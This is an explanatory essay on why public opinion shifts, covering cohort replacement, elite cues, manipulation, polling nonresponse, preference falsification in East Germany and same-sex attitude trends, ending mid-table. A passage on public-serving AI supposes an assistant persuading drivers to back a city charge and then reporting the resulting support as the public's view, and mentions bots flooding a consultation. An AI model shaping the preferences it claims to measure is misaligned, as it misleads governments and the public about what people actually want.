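# Why Public Opinion Shifts, and How an AI Serving the Public Should Respond

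## What can move public opinion, and why a trend line cannot show which

Public opinion is the distribution of views in a population on some matter, such as whether to raise a tax. Pollsters estimate it by asking a sample of people a question. When they repeat the question over months or years, the results form a trend line. A change in the average or majority position is called an aggregate shift.

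Researchers have long disagreed about what causes shifts in public opinion. Kiley and Vaisey (2020) compare three theories in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*. In the first, people take their views from political leaders and change them when the leaders do. In the second, people settle their views when young, so opinion moves only as generations replace one another. In the third, people have real views and revise them when they learn something new. Deliberate manipulation could also cause a shift. The disagreement now matters in practice because governments and companies have begun to use AI systems to work out what a public wants, and the right response to a shift may depend on what caused it.

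### One rise, four explanations

Suppose the share of a country's adults who support charging drivers to enter city centers rises from 40 to 52 percent over twenty years. That would be a sizable shift. In *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, Page and Shapiro (1988) examined 1,128 policy questions that American pollsters had asked more than once between 1935 and the late 1980s. Opinion moved by less than 6 percentage points on 58 percent of them, and nearly half of the significant changes were smaller than 10 points.

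New information could produce the rise. For example, researchers might report that the charge has reduced childhood asthma in every city that has tried it. If this persuades one in five of the 60 percent of the public who did not support the charge, support rises by 12 points.

Cohort replacement could produce this rise without anyone changing their mind. A cohort is the set of people born in the same span of years. Suppose that over the twenty years 30 percent of adults die and young adults take their places. If 30 percent of those who died had supported the charge and 70 percent of the newcomers do, overall support rises by 0.30 × (70 − 30) = 12 points.

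An elite cue is a signal from a party, politician or other leader about what position to take. Suppose 40 percent of the public follows one party, and its leader drops her opposition to the charge. Support among her followers rises from 25 to 55 percent, nobody else changes position, and national support again rises 12 points.

Manipulation influences people by deceiving them, concealing things from them or exploiting weaknesses in their judgment. In this case, a firm that makes toll cameras invents the asthma finding and spreads it through a fake parents' group. One in five of the unpersuaded believes it, so opinion shifts by the same amount as it does with the true report.

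A line through the two polls looks the same in all four histories. Polls from the years between would help a little, since generational turnover cannot cause a jump within one month. But they would not distinguish the history with the true asthma report from the one with the invented report.

### Measuring a cause against its absence

When we say that something caused a shift, we are comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Let Y be support at the second poll, 52 percent, and let Y₀ be what support would have been on the same day if one cause had been absent and everything independent of it had stayed the same. The effect of that cause is Y − Y₀. For information, Y₀ is support if the asthma report had never reached anyone. For an elite cue, it is support if the leader had kept her old position. For cohort replacement, it is support if the population had kept its original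 mix of birth years.

Manipulation needs a more careful baseline, one that removes the deceit but keeps honest advocacy, because the firm could have argued for the charge honestly. Page and Shapiro define true preferences as those people would hold with full and accurate information, and say that elites manipulate people when they lead them away from those preferences. They concede that nobody has full information, so true preferences are unknowable, though an observer can infer a deviation when people have relied on systematically false information. This standard fits lies better than hidden sponsorship. A fake parents' group might pass on an accurate finding, which would bring its audience closer to their true preferences while still deceiving them about who was speaking.

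The effects of several causes need not add up to 12 points. If the leader changed her position because of the asthma report, removing the report would also remove her cue, and the same points would count as effects of both. Causes can also offset each other, as when an event adds 15 points and turnover subtracts 3. A flat line can result from two large movements in opposite directions.

### Why the causes overlap

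Cohort replacement shifts public opinion as some people leave the population and others join it. Information, cues and manipulation are reasons a person comes to hold a view, so a single shift can have both kinds of cause. Kiley and Vaisey recount that in 1972 more than 40 percent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage, and that three decades later the opinion was so rare that the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, dropped the question. However much of that decline came from older people dying, their deaths do not explain why the people who grew up after them thought differently. Those people may have learned something, taken cues from others or been misled while young.

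Cues and information are also hard to separate because a cue often carries information. Page and Shapiro describe how the American public tended to turn against SALT II, a proposed arms treaty with the Soviet Union, when editorials and arms control experts said it would contribute to Soviet missile superiority. Some citizens may have weighed the claim about missiles, while others may have simply trusted the experts. Page and Shapiro say their aggregate data cannot determine how much of each happened. If the experts had known the claim was false, the same statement would have been manipulation.

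### Two rival explanations to check first

All of this assumes that opinion moved. A poll measures only expressed preferences, which are what people say or signal they want in a survey, comment, vote or conversation. Held preferences are what people want, whether or not they say so. The trend line can rise from 40 to 52 while held preferences stay the same.

A poll result can change because the mix of people answering changes. If 70 percent of university graduates and 20 percent of everyone else support the charge, a sample that is 40 percent graduates shows 40 percent support, and one that is 64 percent graduates shows 52 percent. Pollsters weight their samples to prevent this, with varying success. Even a careful change of method can affect the results. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, asked about the public's policy priorities by phone through 2020 and online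 from 2021. Yoon and Yang (2026), in *Social learning drives underprioritization of collective challenges*, warn that the switch may have shifted the level of the series they use.

The other possibility is that people became more willing to say what they already thought. Perhaps 52 percent wanted the charge all along, but 12 percent of the public told interviewers otherwise while drivers in their town were angry about it. Misstating a preference because of social or political pressure is called preference falsification. When the pressure eases, people give their real view and measured support rises. An analyst should test for both possibilities before asking why minds changed, since either could account for the whole 12-point rise.

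### What each kind of data can reveal

Most trend lines come from repeated cross-sections, surveys that ask the same question of a new sample each time. An analyst can sort the answers by year of birth to see whether each cohort's views held steady or shifted. A shift in a cohort's average view, after allowing for who has joined or left the group, is intracohort change, and formulas can divide a trend between this and cohort replacement. American data include an example of each. *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations* finds little difference between generations and larger differences between survey years, with a conservative turn in the 1980s and a liberal drift since the early 2000s. *Public Support for Democracy in the United States Has Declined Generationally* finds that among Americans born after the 1940s, support for democracy drops from one cohort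 to the next, even after adjusting for age.

That adjustment rests on assumptions because age, survey year and birth year cannot vary independently. Anyone aged 40 in 2020, for example, was born in about 1980. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024) explain in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* that no standard regression on cross-sections can separate the effects of all three. A cohort's overall opinion can also hold steady while its members change their minds, if equal numbers switch in each direction.

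A panel survey asks the same people again, so it can detect individual change, but two rounds cannot show whether a change lasted. Suppose a woman answers 2 on a five-point scale and, two years later, 4. The best guess for her third answer is 4 if she has revised her view, but 3, the average of her two answers, if she has a settled view and only departed from it for a while. Kiley and Vaisey used three rounds to compare these predictions on 183 items from the General Social Survey between 2006 and 2014. The settled pattern fitted better overall. Most of the movement was either short-lived or measurement error, and lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people and on high-profile issues. Their method cannot detect an event that pushes everybody the same distance in the same direction, because the equation's constant term absorbs the push. Their result is therefore evidence against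 continual individual revision, but it does not rule out an occasional shock that moves a whole country.

Panels show who changed and for how long, but seldom why. To find causes, researchers use experiments, in which chance decides who receives a message. In *The Causal Effects of Elite Position‐Taking on Voter Attitudes*, Broockman and Butler (2017) worked with sitting US state legislators, who sent their constituents official communications that varied at random. If constituents who got different versions later differ in their views by more than chance would produce, the communications caused the difference. An experiment can also compare two causes. Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, found that party cues had less influence on people who received clear policy information, while urging people to think harder about politics made no measurable difference,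 according to NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026). An experiment establishes that a cause can move opinion, but not whether it did so in a particular country or how many of the 12 points it accounts for.

### The traces each cause should leave

| Cause | Speed | Which groups move | Do they move together? | Do the same individuals change? | Does the change last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
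| New information | Fast, soon after the news | Everyone the news reaches | Usually, by similar amounts | Yes | While the facts still seem true and relevant |
| Cohort replacement | Slow, over decades | None; each cohort stays near its own level | No movement to compare | No | Yes, unless later cohorts differ again |
| Elite cue | Fast, soon after the leader speaks | Mainly the leader's followers | No; rival groups may stay put or move away | Yes | Uncertain; it may fade or reverse with the leader |
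| Manipulation | Fast or slow, following the campaign | Those the campaign reaches | Depends on the targeting | Yes, if it persuades | Uncertain; exposure may undo it |

These are expectations, and some real cases don't fit them. The contrast in speed comes from Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey, who also found, across 56 survey questions in eight countries, that opinion on topics people find hard to discuss changes more through cohort replacement. The expectation that groups move together after news is called parallel updating. Page and Shapiro found that when opinion changes, everybody tends to move together, according to Five Books' *The Rational Public*, a short note on their later book. But leaders of every party sometimes give the same cue, and the shift that follows then looks like a response to information. People also influence one another, so a message that reached a few may spread to groups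 its sender never addressed.

Trend lines are even harder to interpret when opinion is thermostatic, meaning that the public asks for less of a policy because government has supplied more of it, or the reverse. Someone who wants moderate spending will say "more" under a frugal government and "less" under a generous one, even though her preferred level hasn't changed. Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues argue in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* that Americans mostly infer the direction of policy from which party holds the White House. On issues that regularly divide the parties, opinion therefore moves in cycles against the president's side. These swings are fast and they reverse, as a response to a cue might, but they are closer to a response to information.

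The manipulation row is the weakest. People who believe a falsehood respond to it as they would to a fact, so opinion data alone will rarely expose it. An investigator needs evidence of whether the claim was true, who paid for it, and whether they hid their involvement.

### AI systems that act for a public

A public-serving AI is an AI system that acts or advises on behalf of a political community and takes that community's preferences as a guide. A modest example is the British government's tool Consult, which sorts the public's replies to government consultations into themes. In a review of the water industry, Consult handled more than 50,000 responses in about two hours, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The Department for Science, Innovation and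 Technology's *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* describes the department's plan to use the tool on major consultations without officials reading every response, though they would still review the themes.

In a looser example, the AI company OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document describing the models' intended behavior. People largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company changed it in response to disagreements. More ambitious systems may follow. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), fine-tuned language models predicted which of two policies a person would prefer about 70 to 77 percent of the time. The thesis treats letting such models decide on citizens' behalf as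 a natural next step if they become accurate enough.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) suggests that, because public attitudes change, keeping AI aligned may require periodically asking affected populations for their preferences and updating the models' behavior to match. A system that never did this would risk value lock-in, holding people or policy to past values after the public has moved on. However, asking again only records the preferences people express and doesn't show why they changed.

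Fabricated input can reverse the apparent balance of opinion in a public consultation. It consists of expressed preferences that belong to no real person or to a person who never gave them. A British consultation on smoking and vaping in 2023 drew 118,756 responses, of which the health department identified 90,835 as fraudulent. Nearly all of the bot responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, whereas four out of five valid respondents supported them, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). A tool that only sorted the replies by theme would have shown majority opposition to the restrictions.

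Screening out bots does not help when real people hold a view because someone deceived them. Page and Shapiro wrote that "responsiveness to manipulated preferences would be nothing to celebrate." AI may make such deception more common. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that can pay to shift public opinion. When the elite has no later decisions to plan for, it leaves opinion alone if the public already agrees or if persuasion costs too much. Otherwise, it raises support only to one half, which is enough to win under majority rule. If persuasion becomes cheaper, the elite can afford more of these shifts.

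An AI system that measures the public's preferences may also be changing them. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that if preferences depend on how an AI system operates, satisfying them "shapes people rather than serving them." If an assistant persuaded drivers to support the city charge and later told the government that support had reached 52 percent, that figure would partly reflect the assistant's own influence.

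## US polls in 2012 and East Germany in 1989: answers that changed more than opinions

In mid-September 2012, President Barack Obama, a Democrat, led his Republican challenger, Mitt Romney, by about 4 points in the polls. They debated on October 3, and most commentators thought Obama did badly. Over the following week, Romney led in nine of twelve published polls. East Germans had held no mass demonstration since 1953, but in the autumn of 1989 they filled the streets of Leipzig every Monday.

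Most of the movement in US polls in 2012 came from a change in who was answering pollsters. In East Germany in 1989, much of the apparent shift in opinion came from people saying openly what they had long kept to themselves, though some of them were also learning new things. In both cases, observers thought the public was changing its mind.

### The swing after the first debate

*The Mythical Swing Voter* (Gelman, Goel and colleagues, 2016) describes an oddity in the Pew Research Center's polls. Registered voters in Pew's September sample preferred Obama by 51 to 42 percent, but those in a new sample three weeks later, just after the debate, split 46 to 46. Pew also asked people how they had voted in 2008, when Obama beat John McCain. In September 47 percent recalled voting for Obama and 32 percent for McCain, but in October the figures were 42 and 37. Since past votes cannot change, either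 people were misremembering their 2008 vote to suit a new preference or the October sample had more Republicans. Pew's data could not show which, because the two samples had no members in common.

If the October sample did have more Republicans, the likely reason is differential nonresponse, where supporters of one side become less willing to answer than supporters of the other. For example, a pollster might call 10,000 voters, half of them for Obama and half for Romney. If one in ten on each side agrees to talk before the debate, the pollster hears from 500 supporters of each candidate and reports a tie. If Obama's supporters don't feel like discussing politics after the debate and only 8 percent of them answer, the pollster hears from 400 Obama supporters and 500 Romney supporters. The poll then puts Obama at 44 percent, a drop of almost 6 points, even though he hasn't lost any votes.

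If a share p of the public supports a candidate, and those supporters respond at rate a while everyone else responds at rate b, the poll will show support of pa / (pa + (1 − p)b). For a given p, this result depends only on the ratio of a to b. Pew's typical response rate at the time was under 10 percent, so low that a two-point gap in response rates between the sides is enough to change the poll result enough to make news.

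Pollsters try to correct lopsided samples by weighting each respondent by her group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. If women are 52 percent of voters and 40 percent of the sample, each woman counts as 1.3 people. The correction works when the women who answered resemble the women who did not.

Most polls weight by characteristics such as age, sex, race and education. That would not help in the example above if the Obama supporters who stopped answering had the same mix of these characteristics as everyone else. Weighting by party would restore the tie if all of Obama's supporters were Democrats and all of Romney's were Republicans, because each Democrat would count as 1.125 people and each Republican as 0.9. But party identification can change, so most media pollsters avoid weighting by it. When a disappointed Obama voter stops calling herself a Democrat, weighting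 the sample to the old number of Democrats hides a real change.

### The Xbox panel

Gelman and colleagues avoided this problem by asking the same people repeatedly. They offered a daily poll on the Xbox gaming platform in the 45 days before the election, and 345,858 people completed 750,148 interviews. On their first visit, people gave their party, ideology and 2008 vote. The analysis used the 83,283 people who had answered at least once before the debate, so the researchers could weight by party as recorded before the debate could affect it.

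The panel was far from representative of the electorate, since 93 percent of its members were men and 66 percent were under 30. But it was large enough to make up for that, and even the women numbered more than 5,000. The researchers used multilevel regression and post-stratification. They divided the electorate into 6,528 cells, one for each combination of sex, age group, race, education and state. A statistical model then estimated Obama's support in each cell, drawing on similar cells where respondents were few. The researchers averaged these estimates, weighting each cell by its share of the 2008 electorate in exit polls. A second version also divided people by party, ideology and 2008 vote, which made 176,256 cells.

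When the estimates were adjusted only for demographics, Obama's support fell by 6 points in the four days after the debate, much as it had in the media polls. When they were also adjusted for political characteristics, it fell by between 2 and 3 points, and Obama never lost the lead. Gelman and colleagues also found that for about two weeks after the debate, Democrats were much less likely than Republicans to fill in the survey, even among people of the same age, sex, race, education and state.

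The panel also tracked individuals, 12,425 of whom answered both in the week before the debate and the week after. The researchers estimated from their answers that 3 percent of the electorate changed their stated choice. Only 0.5 percent went from Obama to Romney, and 0.2 percent went the other way. The most common change was from Obama to "other", a category that included the undecided.

These estimates assume that within each cell the people who answered were like the people who did not. They would understate Obama's loss of support if the Democrats who stopped answering were the ones whose enthusiasm for him had cooled. A second panel makes this less likely. RAND, a research organization, paid 3,666 people two dollars an interview to answer every week, and about 80 percent did so, which left little room for one side to drop out. Obama's share of the two-party vote in that panel fell to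 a low of 51 percent after the debate, close to the Xbox panel's 50, whereas in Pew's polls it had fallen from 55 to 48.

The original polls could have been wrong about preferences but right about the coming election if people who won't talk to a pollster also don't vote, but Gelman and colleagues regard this as speculative. Democrats were answering the Xbox survey at their old rate by the third debate, and they made up 37 to 39 percent of voters in every presidential election from 1984 to 2012.

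The result covers a few weeks of one campaign in a polarized country, where few people were open to switching, so it does not imply that every fast swing is an artifact. *Big if true* (Gelman, Bullock and Sood, 2026), which shares an author with this study, questions the popular idea that seemingly minor stimuli easily sway voters.

### One in five young Americans

When different people answer a poll, they may also take more or less care over their answers. In December 2023 The Economist's *One in five young Americans thinks the Holocaust is a myth* reported that 20 percent of adults under 30 had agreed in a poll that the Holocaust is a myth. Education did not seem to be a cause, since the proportion was similar at every level of schooling, and the article suggested that social media might play a role.

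The respondents came from an opt-in panel, which people join by signing up online. In January 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,140 adults five of the poll's questions, using a panel that it recruits by mail through random sampling. In this survey, 3 percent of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, the same as in every other age group. Young people also gave less conservative answers about abortion in Pew's survey than in the opt-in poll, and Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked* notes that many other polls had results similar to Pew's on this.

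Pew's explanation, as UnHerd reported it, is that opt-in polls attract "bogus respondents" who click through as fast as they can to collect a reward. If 3 percent of sincere young respondents agree with the statement, and every careless respondent clicks "agree", then careless respondents need to be about 18 percent of the young people in the sample to bring the total to 20 percent. If only half of them click "agree", they need to be about 36 percent. Those shares are large, but they are shares of people who *said* they were under 30, and someone who is not reading the questions may give any age. Careless clicking would also produce the flat pattern across education levels that puzzled The Economist.

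Weighting does not remove such people, because it relies on the age and sex they enter. It can make the problem worse by counting a careless 50-year-old who claimed to be 22 as several young adults. Language models can now fill in questionnaires too, which adds to the difficulty.

Neither poll was part of a trend. But anyone who compared the December figure with an older survey that used a random sample would have seen an apparent surge in Holocaust denial among young people, and might have looked for videos to explain it.

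### Silence and sudden opposition in East Germany

In June 1953 half a million East Germans joined a revolt against the communist government, which put it down by force. For the next 36 years mass demonstrations were unheard of. Then, starting on September 25, 1989, people in Leipzig marched on thirteen consecutive Mondays (Lohmann 1997, *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*). Turnout peaked on November 6 at more than 300,000. The Berlin Wall fell a few days later, and within a year East Germany no longer existed.

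That April, Kuran (1989) had published a theory of such surprises in *Sparks and prairie fires*. He argued that people who dislike their government tend to hide their dislike as long as the opposition looks weak, so a government can seem unshakeable when hardly anyone wants it. His main example was Iran. In a study from September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled, the CIA concluded that the country was an island of stability. In the spring of 1978, even Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the revolution from exile, told close associates that the Shah would survive.

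Kuran's model gives each person a private preference, x, which is the position she would take in a secret ballot. It runs from 0, complete agreement with the government, to 1, complete agreement with the opposition. In public she has to side with one or the other, and she weighs two things. The first is reputation: each side can reward its supporters better the more of them it has. The second is integrity: misstating her view troubles her, and it troubles her more the further she strays from it. Her effect on who governs is too small to enter into it. If S is the share of the public that openly backs the opposition, she will back it too when

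F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x).

Here F and f are the reputational rewards that the opposition and the government can offer, and N is the satisfaction she gets from being true to herself. If all three rise one for one with the quantity in brackets and neither side has any other advantage, the condition reduces to x + S > 1. A woman with x = 0.9, who detests the government, speaks up once more than 10 percent of the public has. Her neighbor, with x = 0.6, waits until more than 40 percent have. If a pollster had called while S was near zero, both would have praised the government.

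In this account, what people say in public can change even when their opinions do not change at all. When people misrepresent their views, which Kuran calls preference falsification, ordinary surveys cannot detect their opposition. Once that opposition becomes public, historians find plenty of grievances to explain it, and the revolution seems inevitable in hindsight.

### A hundred people in a square

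A person's threshold is the level of S at which she joins. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, had worked out what happens when people's thresholds differ. The theory applies to any choice between two actions where what a person stands to gain or lose depends on how many others have already chosen each one, such as whether to join a strike, leave a dull lecture or take part in a riot.

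In Granovetter's example, 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and the riot grows until all 100 have joined.

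If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one rioter. The average threshold rises from 49.50 to 49.51. A newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. Granovetter concludes that "it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes."

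The hazard applies to public opinion. If the people in the square were declaring opposition to a government, an observer counting declarations would find 100 percent opposed in the first case and 1 percent in the second. If one member left between two counts of the same crowd, the observer could report a swing of 99 points.

Real crowds are probably less sensitive to small changes than this. The collapse depends on people following their thresholds exactly, so that a person whose threshold is 2 will wait forever beside a single rioter. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) instead gave each person a probability of acting that rises smoothly as the crowd approaches their threshold. At one setting, a person with threshold 2 has a 45 percent chance of joining a lone rioter at each step, and a person with threshold 3 has a 40 percent chance, so someone soon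 joins. Most of the unpredictability that Granovetter had found disappeared in their simulations. They also found that chance can start a movement without an instigator, because eventually someone acts before the crowd reaches their threshold. Their results don't overturn the main point that a group can get stuck at a level of participation that does not match what its members want.

### What turnout taught the people of Leipzig

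Kuran treats private preferences as fixed during the revolution. If that were true of East Germany, only what people expressed would have changed in 1989. Lohmann's *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994) argues that people also learned from the protests. It interprets 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991 as an informational cascade, in which people draw conclusions from what they see others do. Each East German knew a little about how bad the government was, mostly from personal experience. The marches pooled that knowledge in public, which brought the government down.

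A resident who had thought her troubles with the state were bad luck could see a crowd of 300,000 and conclude that they were not. She would learn more the further the turnout exceeded her expectations, and more if the marchers included ordinary people like her dentist rather than only known dissidents. On this view, people's private preferences changed too, so part of the shift should be classed as a response to new information.

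Turnout figures alone cannot show how much each account explains, because a crowd that grows faster and faster fits both. The later demonstrations are somewhat more helpful. By 1991 marching was no longer dangerous, so a theory based only on fear would predict plenty of marchers. Instead the demonstrations slowly died out, which Lohmann argues was because they had less left to reveal. But many people may have stopped because the old government was gone.

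Hirschman (1993), in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, argues that mass flight to West Germany and mass protest together brought down the East German government, whereas in the past people had tended to choose one or the other. Everyone who stayed could see others leaving, and could have learned from that, as well as from the protests, how their neighbors felt.

The best evidence on private views comes from surveys that the public barely knew about. East Germany's Central Institute for Youth Research polled young people on paper and in groups, so that nobody could trace an answer to its author. Its samples usually exceeded 1,000 and were randomly selected inside large units such as factories and school districts, but they did not represent the whole population. In internal polls of this kind, young people's identification with the state peaked in the mid-1970s.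 This suggests that private support declined for more than a decade before public support collapsed within a few weeks. An analyst who saw only public behavior would have dated the entire change to the autumn of 1989.

Förster (2006), in *Warum viele junge Ostdeutsche den Kapitalismus wieder loswerden wollen*, reports on a panel study that began in 1987 and asked the same young East Germans, from age 14 to age 32, how confident they were about the way their part of the country was developing. Because the study started before the marches, it does not depend on what people later remembered thinking.

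The weakness of the surveys taken afterwards is that they relied on memory. In *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, Opp, Voss and Gern used interviews with a representative sample of 1,300 Leipzig residents in late 1990 and concluded that political discontent, more than economic discontent, had led people to protest. Many respondents also said they had believed their own participation would make a difference. Lohmann objects that respondents already knew the protests had succeeded, and doubts that they would have given the same answers after a failure.

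### Measuring views that people hide

Researchers who suspect preference falsification can test for it in several ways. The simplest is to let people answer on paper or on a screen with no interviewer present. The difference between those answers and the ones given aloud is a rough measure of social pressure. The comparison is fair only if people are randomly assigned to a method, since those who pick up the phone may differ from those who fill in a web form. Respondents must also trust that their answers are anonymous. Teenagers completing a state institute's questionnaire in East German classrooms had some reason to doubt this, so even those polls may have overstated loyalty.

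A list experiment hides each respondent's view of a sensitive statement, even from the researcher. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements and reports how many it agrees with, but not which ones. The other group does the same with a list that adds the sensitive statement. If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.5, the difference implies that 40 percent agree with the sensitive statement. A respondent's count reveals their view of that statement only if they agree with all five statements or none.

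The protection makes the estimate less precise. If there are 1,000 respondents and the number of harmless statements they accept has a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is about 13 points, compared with about 3 for a direct question. Matching the direct question's precision would take roughly 18 times as many people.

Careless respondents are a particular problem in list experiments because they inflate the estimate. Respondents who pick a number at random will average 2 on the shorter list and 2.5 on the longer one, which raises the estimate as much as if half of them held the view. If a tenth of the sample answers this way, a view that nobody holds will appear to have 5 percent support. A list experiment on Holocaust denial in an opt-in panel could therefore have produced another false alarm, which would have looked more trustworthy than the first.

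Paying people is another way to encourage honesty. Lohmann complains that ordinary surveys neither reward true answers nor penalize false ones, and prefers laboratory experiments in which people's choices have consequences for them. Paying for correct answers works well for facts, and for guesses about what other people think, because researchers can check them. They can't check a private opinion, so they can't pay people for reporting it truthfully. Even with facts, a bonus may only prompt people to give the answer they expect the researcher to count as right.

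Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) combined several of these tools in *Misperceived Social Norms*, a study of 500 young married men in Riyadh. Husbands in Saudi Arabia at the time had the final say on whether their wives took jobs. In private, 87 percent of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then asked each man to guess how many of the others in his session had agreed, and offered a reward for the best guess. About three-quarters guessed too low.

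The researchers then told the true figure to some of the men, chosen at random. At the end, every man could choose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had learned the figure, 32 percent chose the service, compared with 23 percent of the others. Several months later, 16 percent of the wives of the informed men had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the other wives, although the researchers could not confirm a rise in employment.

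Learning that their neighbors already agreed with them was enough to change what some of the men did, even though they had heard no argument in favor of women working. The experiment isolates a mechanism that Leipzig's crowds may have set off on a far larger scale. Its weaknesses are that the men were young and lived in one city, and that some may have given the private answer they thought researchers wanted to hear. To check for that, the researchers ran a list experiment as part of the project, and its estimate of support was close to the direct answers.

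The main difficulty in using all these tools to study a shift is timing. In the imaginary city-center charge example, support rose from 40 to 52 percent. If list experiments had put support at 52 percent in both years, that would mean people had only become more candid, while a 12-point rise in the list estimate would mean they had changed their minds. But somebody would have had to run the first list experiment twenty years earlier, before there was any shift to explain. The samples would also have to be large. With 1,000 respondents each time, the margin of error on the change between the two estimates would be about 19 points, which is more than the rise itself. Reducing it to 6 points would take close to 10,000 people in each survey.

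## American acceptance of same-sex relationships: separating generational turnover from changed minds

Generational turnover is easier to test for than hidden opinion because nearly every survey records people's ages, so an analyst can sort answers to decades-old polls by year of birth. American views of same-sex relationships suit this method well because interviewers have asked the public the same question for half a century, and the answers to few other questions have changed as much.

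### One question since 1973

The General Social Survey asks people whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are always wrong, almost always wrong, wrong only sometimes, or not wrong at all. According to the counts in the survey's *homosex* codebook entry, 11 percent of those who chose one of these answers said "not wrong at all" in 1973, and 13 percent did in 1990. The figure then rose to 29 percent in 2000, 42 percent in 2010 and 62 percent in 2021, and was 61 percent in 2022.

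These figures are unweighted, so they differ by a point or two from estimates that use the survey's weights. NORC, which runs the survey, began combining web questionnaires with face-to-face interviews during the pandemic and has continued to do so, according to its *America's Social Mirror* (2025). Some of the rise from 57 percent in 2018 to 62 percent in 2021 may therefore reflect a change in who answered, or people being more candid when they type an answer than when they say it to an interviewer. But the figure had already risen by 44 points between 1990 and 2018, before the survey added web questionnaires.

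Opinion also moved more before 1990 than the headline figure suggests. The share who answered "always wrong" rose from 74 percent in 1973 to 78 percent in 1987. *America's liberalization in attitudes toward homosexuality, 1973 to 1998* finds that Americans' moral disapproval of homosexuality grew until 1990, while their willingness to restrict gay people's civil liberties fell steadily throughout the period.

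### Splitting a change into two parts

Firebaugh (1992), in *Where does social change come from?*, showed how to use repeated surveys and a little algebra to estimate how much of a shift comes from cohort replacement and how much from change within cohorts.

Divide the adult population into groups by year of birth. Let s be a group's share of all adults and y the average support within it. National support is then the sum of s × y over all the groups. Between two surveys, a group's contribution goes from s₀y₀ to s₁y₁, and the difference can be rewritten as

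s₁y₁ − s₀y₀ = (s₁ − s₀) × (y₀ + y₁)/2 + (s₀ + s₁)/2 × (y₁ − y₀).

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms it, because the terms s₁y₀ and s₀y₁ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus. Adding up over all the groups gives

change in national support = sum of (change in share × average support) + sum of (average share × change in support),

where "average" means the midpoint between the two surveys. The part that comes from changing shares is cohort replacement. The part that comes from changing support is intracohort change.

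Suppose that between two surveys, people born in the earlier half of the birth years fall from 60 to 40 percent of adults, and their support rises from 20 to 30 percent. People born in the later half grow from 40 to 60 percent of adults, and their support rises from 50 to 60 percent. National support rises 16 points, from 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 50 = 32 percent to 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 60 = 48 percent.

Replacement adds a net 6 points. The older group's share of the population falls by 20 percentage points at an average support of 25 percent, which takes away 5 points, and the younger group's share rises by 20 percentage points at an average support of 55 percent, which adds 11. Intracohort change adds another 10 points, because each group averages half the population and its support rises by 10 points. Together, the two components account for the full 16-point increase.

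Midpoints are one possible baseline, and the data don't determine which baseline is correct. *Visualizing the Dynamics of Opinion Change* (Keskintürk 2026) uses the starting values instead, which leaves a third term for the interaction between replacement and intracohort change. In the example, that term is zero because both groups moved by the same amount. If the older group had stayed at 20 percent and the younger had risen from 50 to 70, national support would have risen by 18 points: 6 from replacement, 8 from intracohort change and 4 from the interaction. The interaction arises because the younger group was both growing and changing its mind. The midpoint formula divides those 4 points equally, which brings replacement to 8 points and intracohort change to 10.

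The balance between the two parts can vary a good deal during a single trend. Keskintürk applies the method to the decline in support for laws against interracial marriage. Between the surveys of the late 1970s and those of the early 1980s, support fell by 4.7 points, of which replacement accounts for 4.5. Between the late 1980s and the early 1990s, it fell by 6.9 points, of which replacement accounts for only 2.5 and change within cohorts for 4.3.

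Intracohort change usually means, roughly, that people changed their minds, but it can also occur when nobody does. Suppose that of 100 people born in the same year, 40 approve of something and 60 do not. If ten of the disapprovers die and none of the approvers do, approval in the cohort rises from 40 to 44 percent. Immigration can have the same effect, and so can a growing reluctance on one side to answer surveys, as in the American polls of October 2012. Keskintürk lists among the method's assumptions that, within a group, who leaves, who arrives and who takes part are unrelated to what people think.

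### The published split

With two groups the arithmetic is easy. In the General Social Survey, though, respondents' birth years run from 1884 to 1996, and a single survey contains only a handful of people from each. Firebaugh's linear method avoids the problem by fitting one equation to all the respondents in a period:

support = constant + m × survey year + n × birth year.

Here m is the yearly rise in support among people born in the same year, and n is how much higher support is, within a single survey, among people born one year later. Intracohort change is m times the number of years between the first and last surveys. Cohort replacement is n times the change in respondents' average birth year.

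Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, applied this to the answers of 39,772 people between 1973 and 2018, counting only "not wrong at all" as acceptance. From 2002 to 2018, for example, m was 1.31 points a year, or 21.0 points over the 16 years. The birth-year coefficient, n, was 0.56 points. The average respondent in 2018 was born almost 15 years later than in 2002, so replacement contributed 8.2 points.

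| Period | Total change (points) | Intracohort change | Cohort replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | 3.5 | −4.6 | 4.8 |
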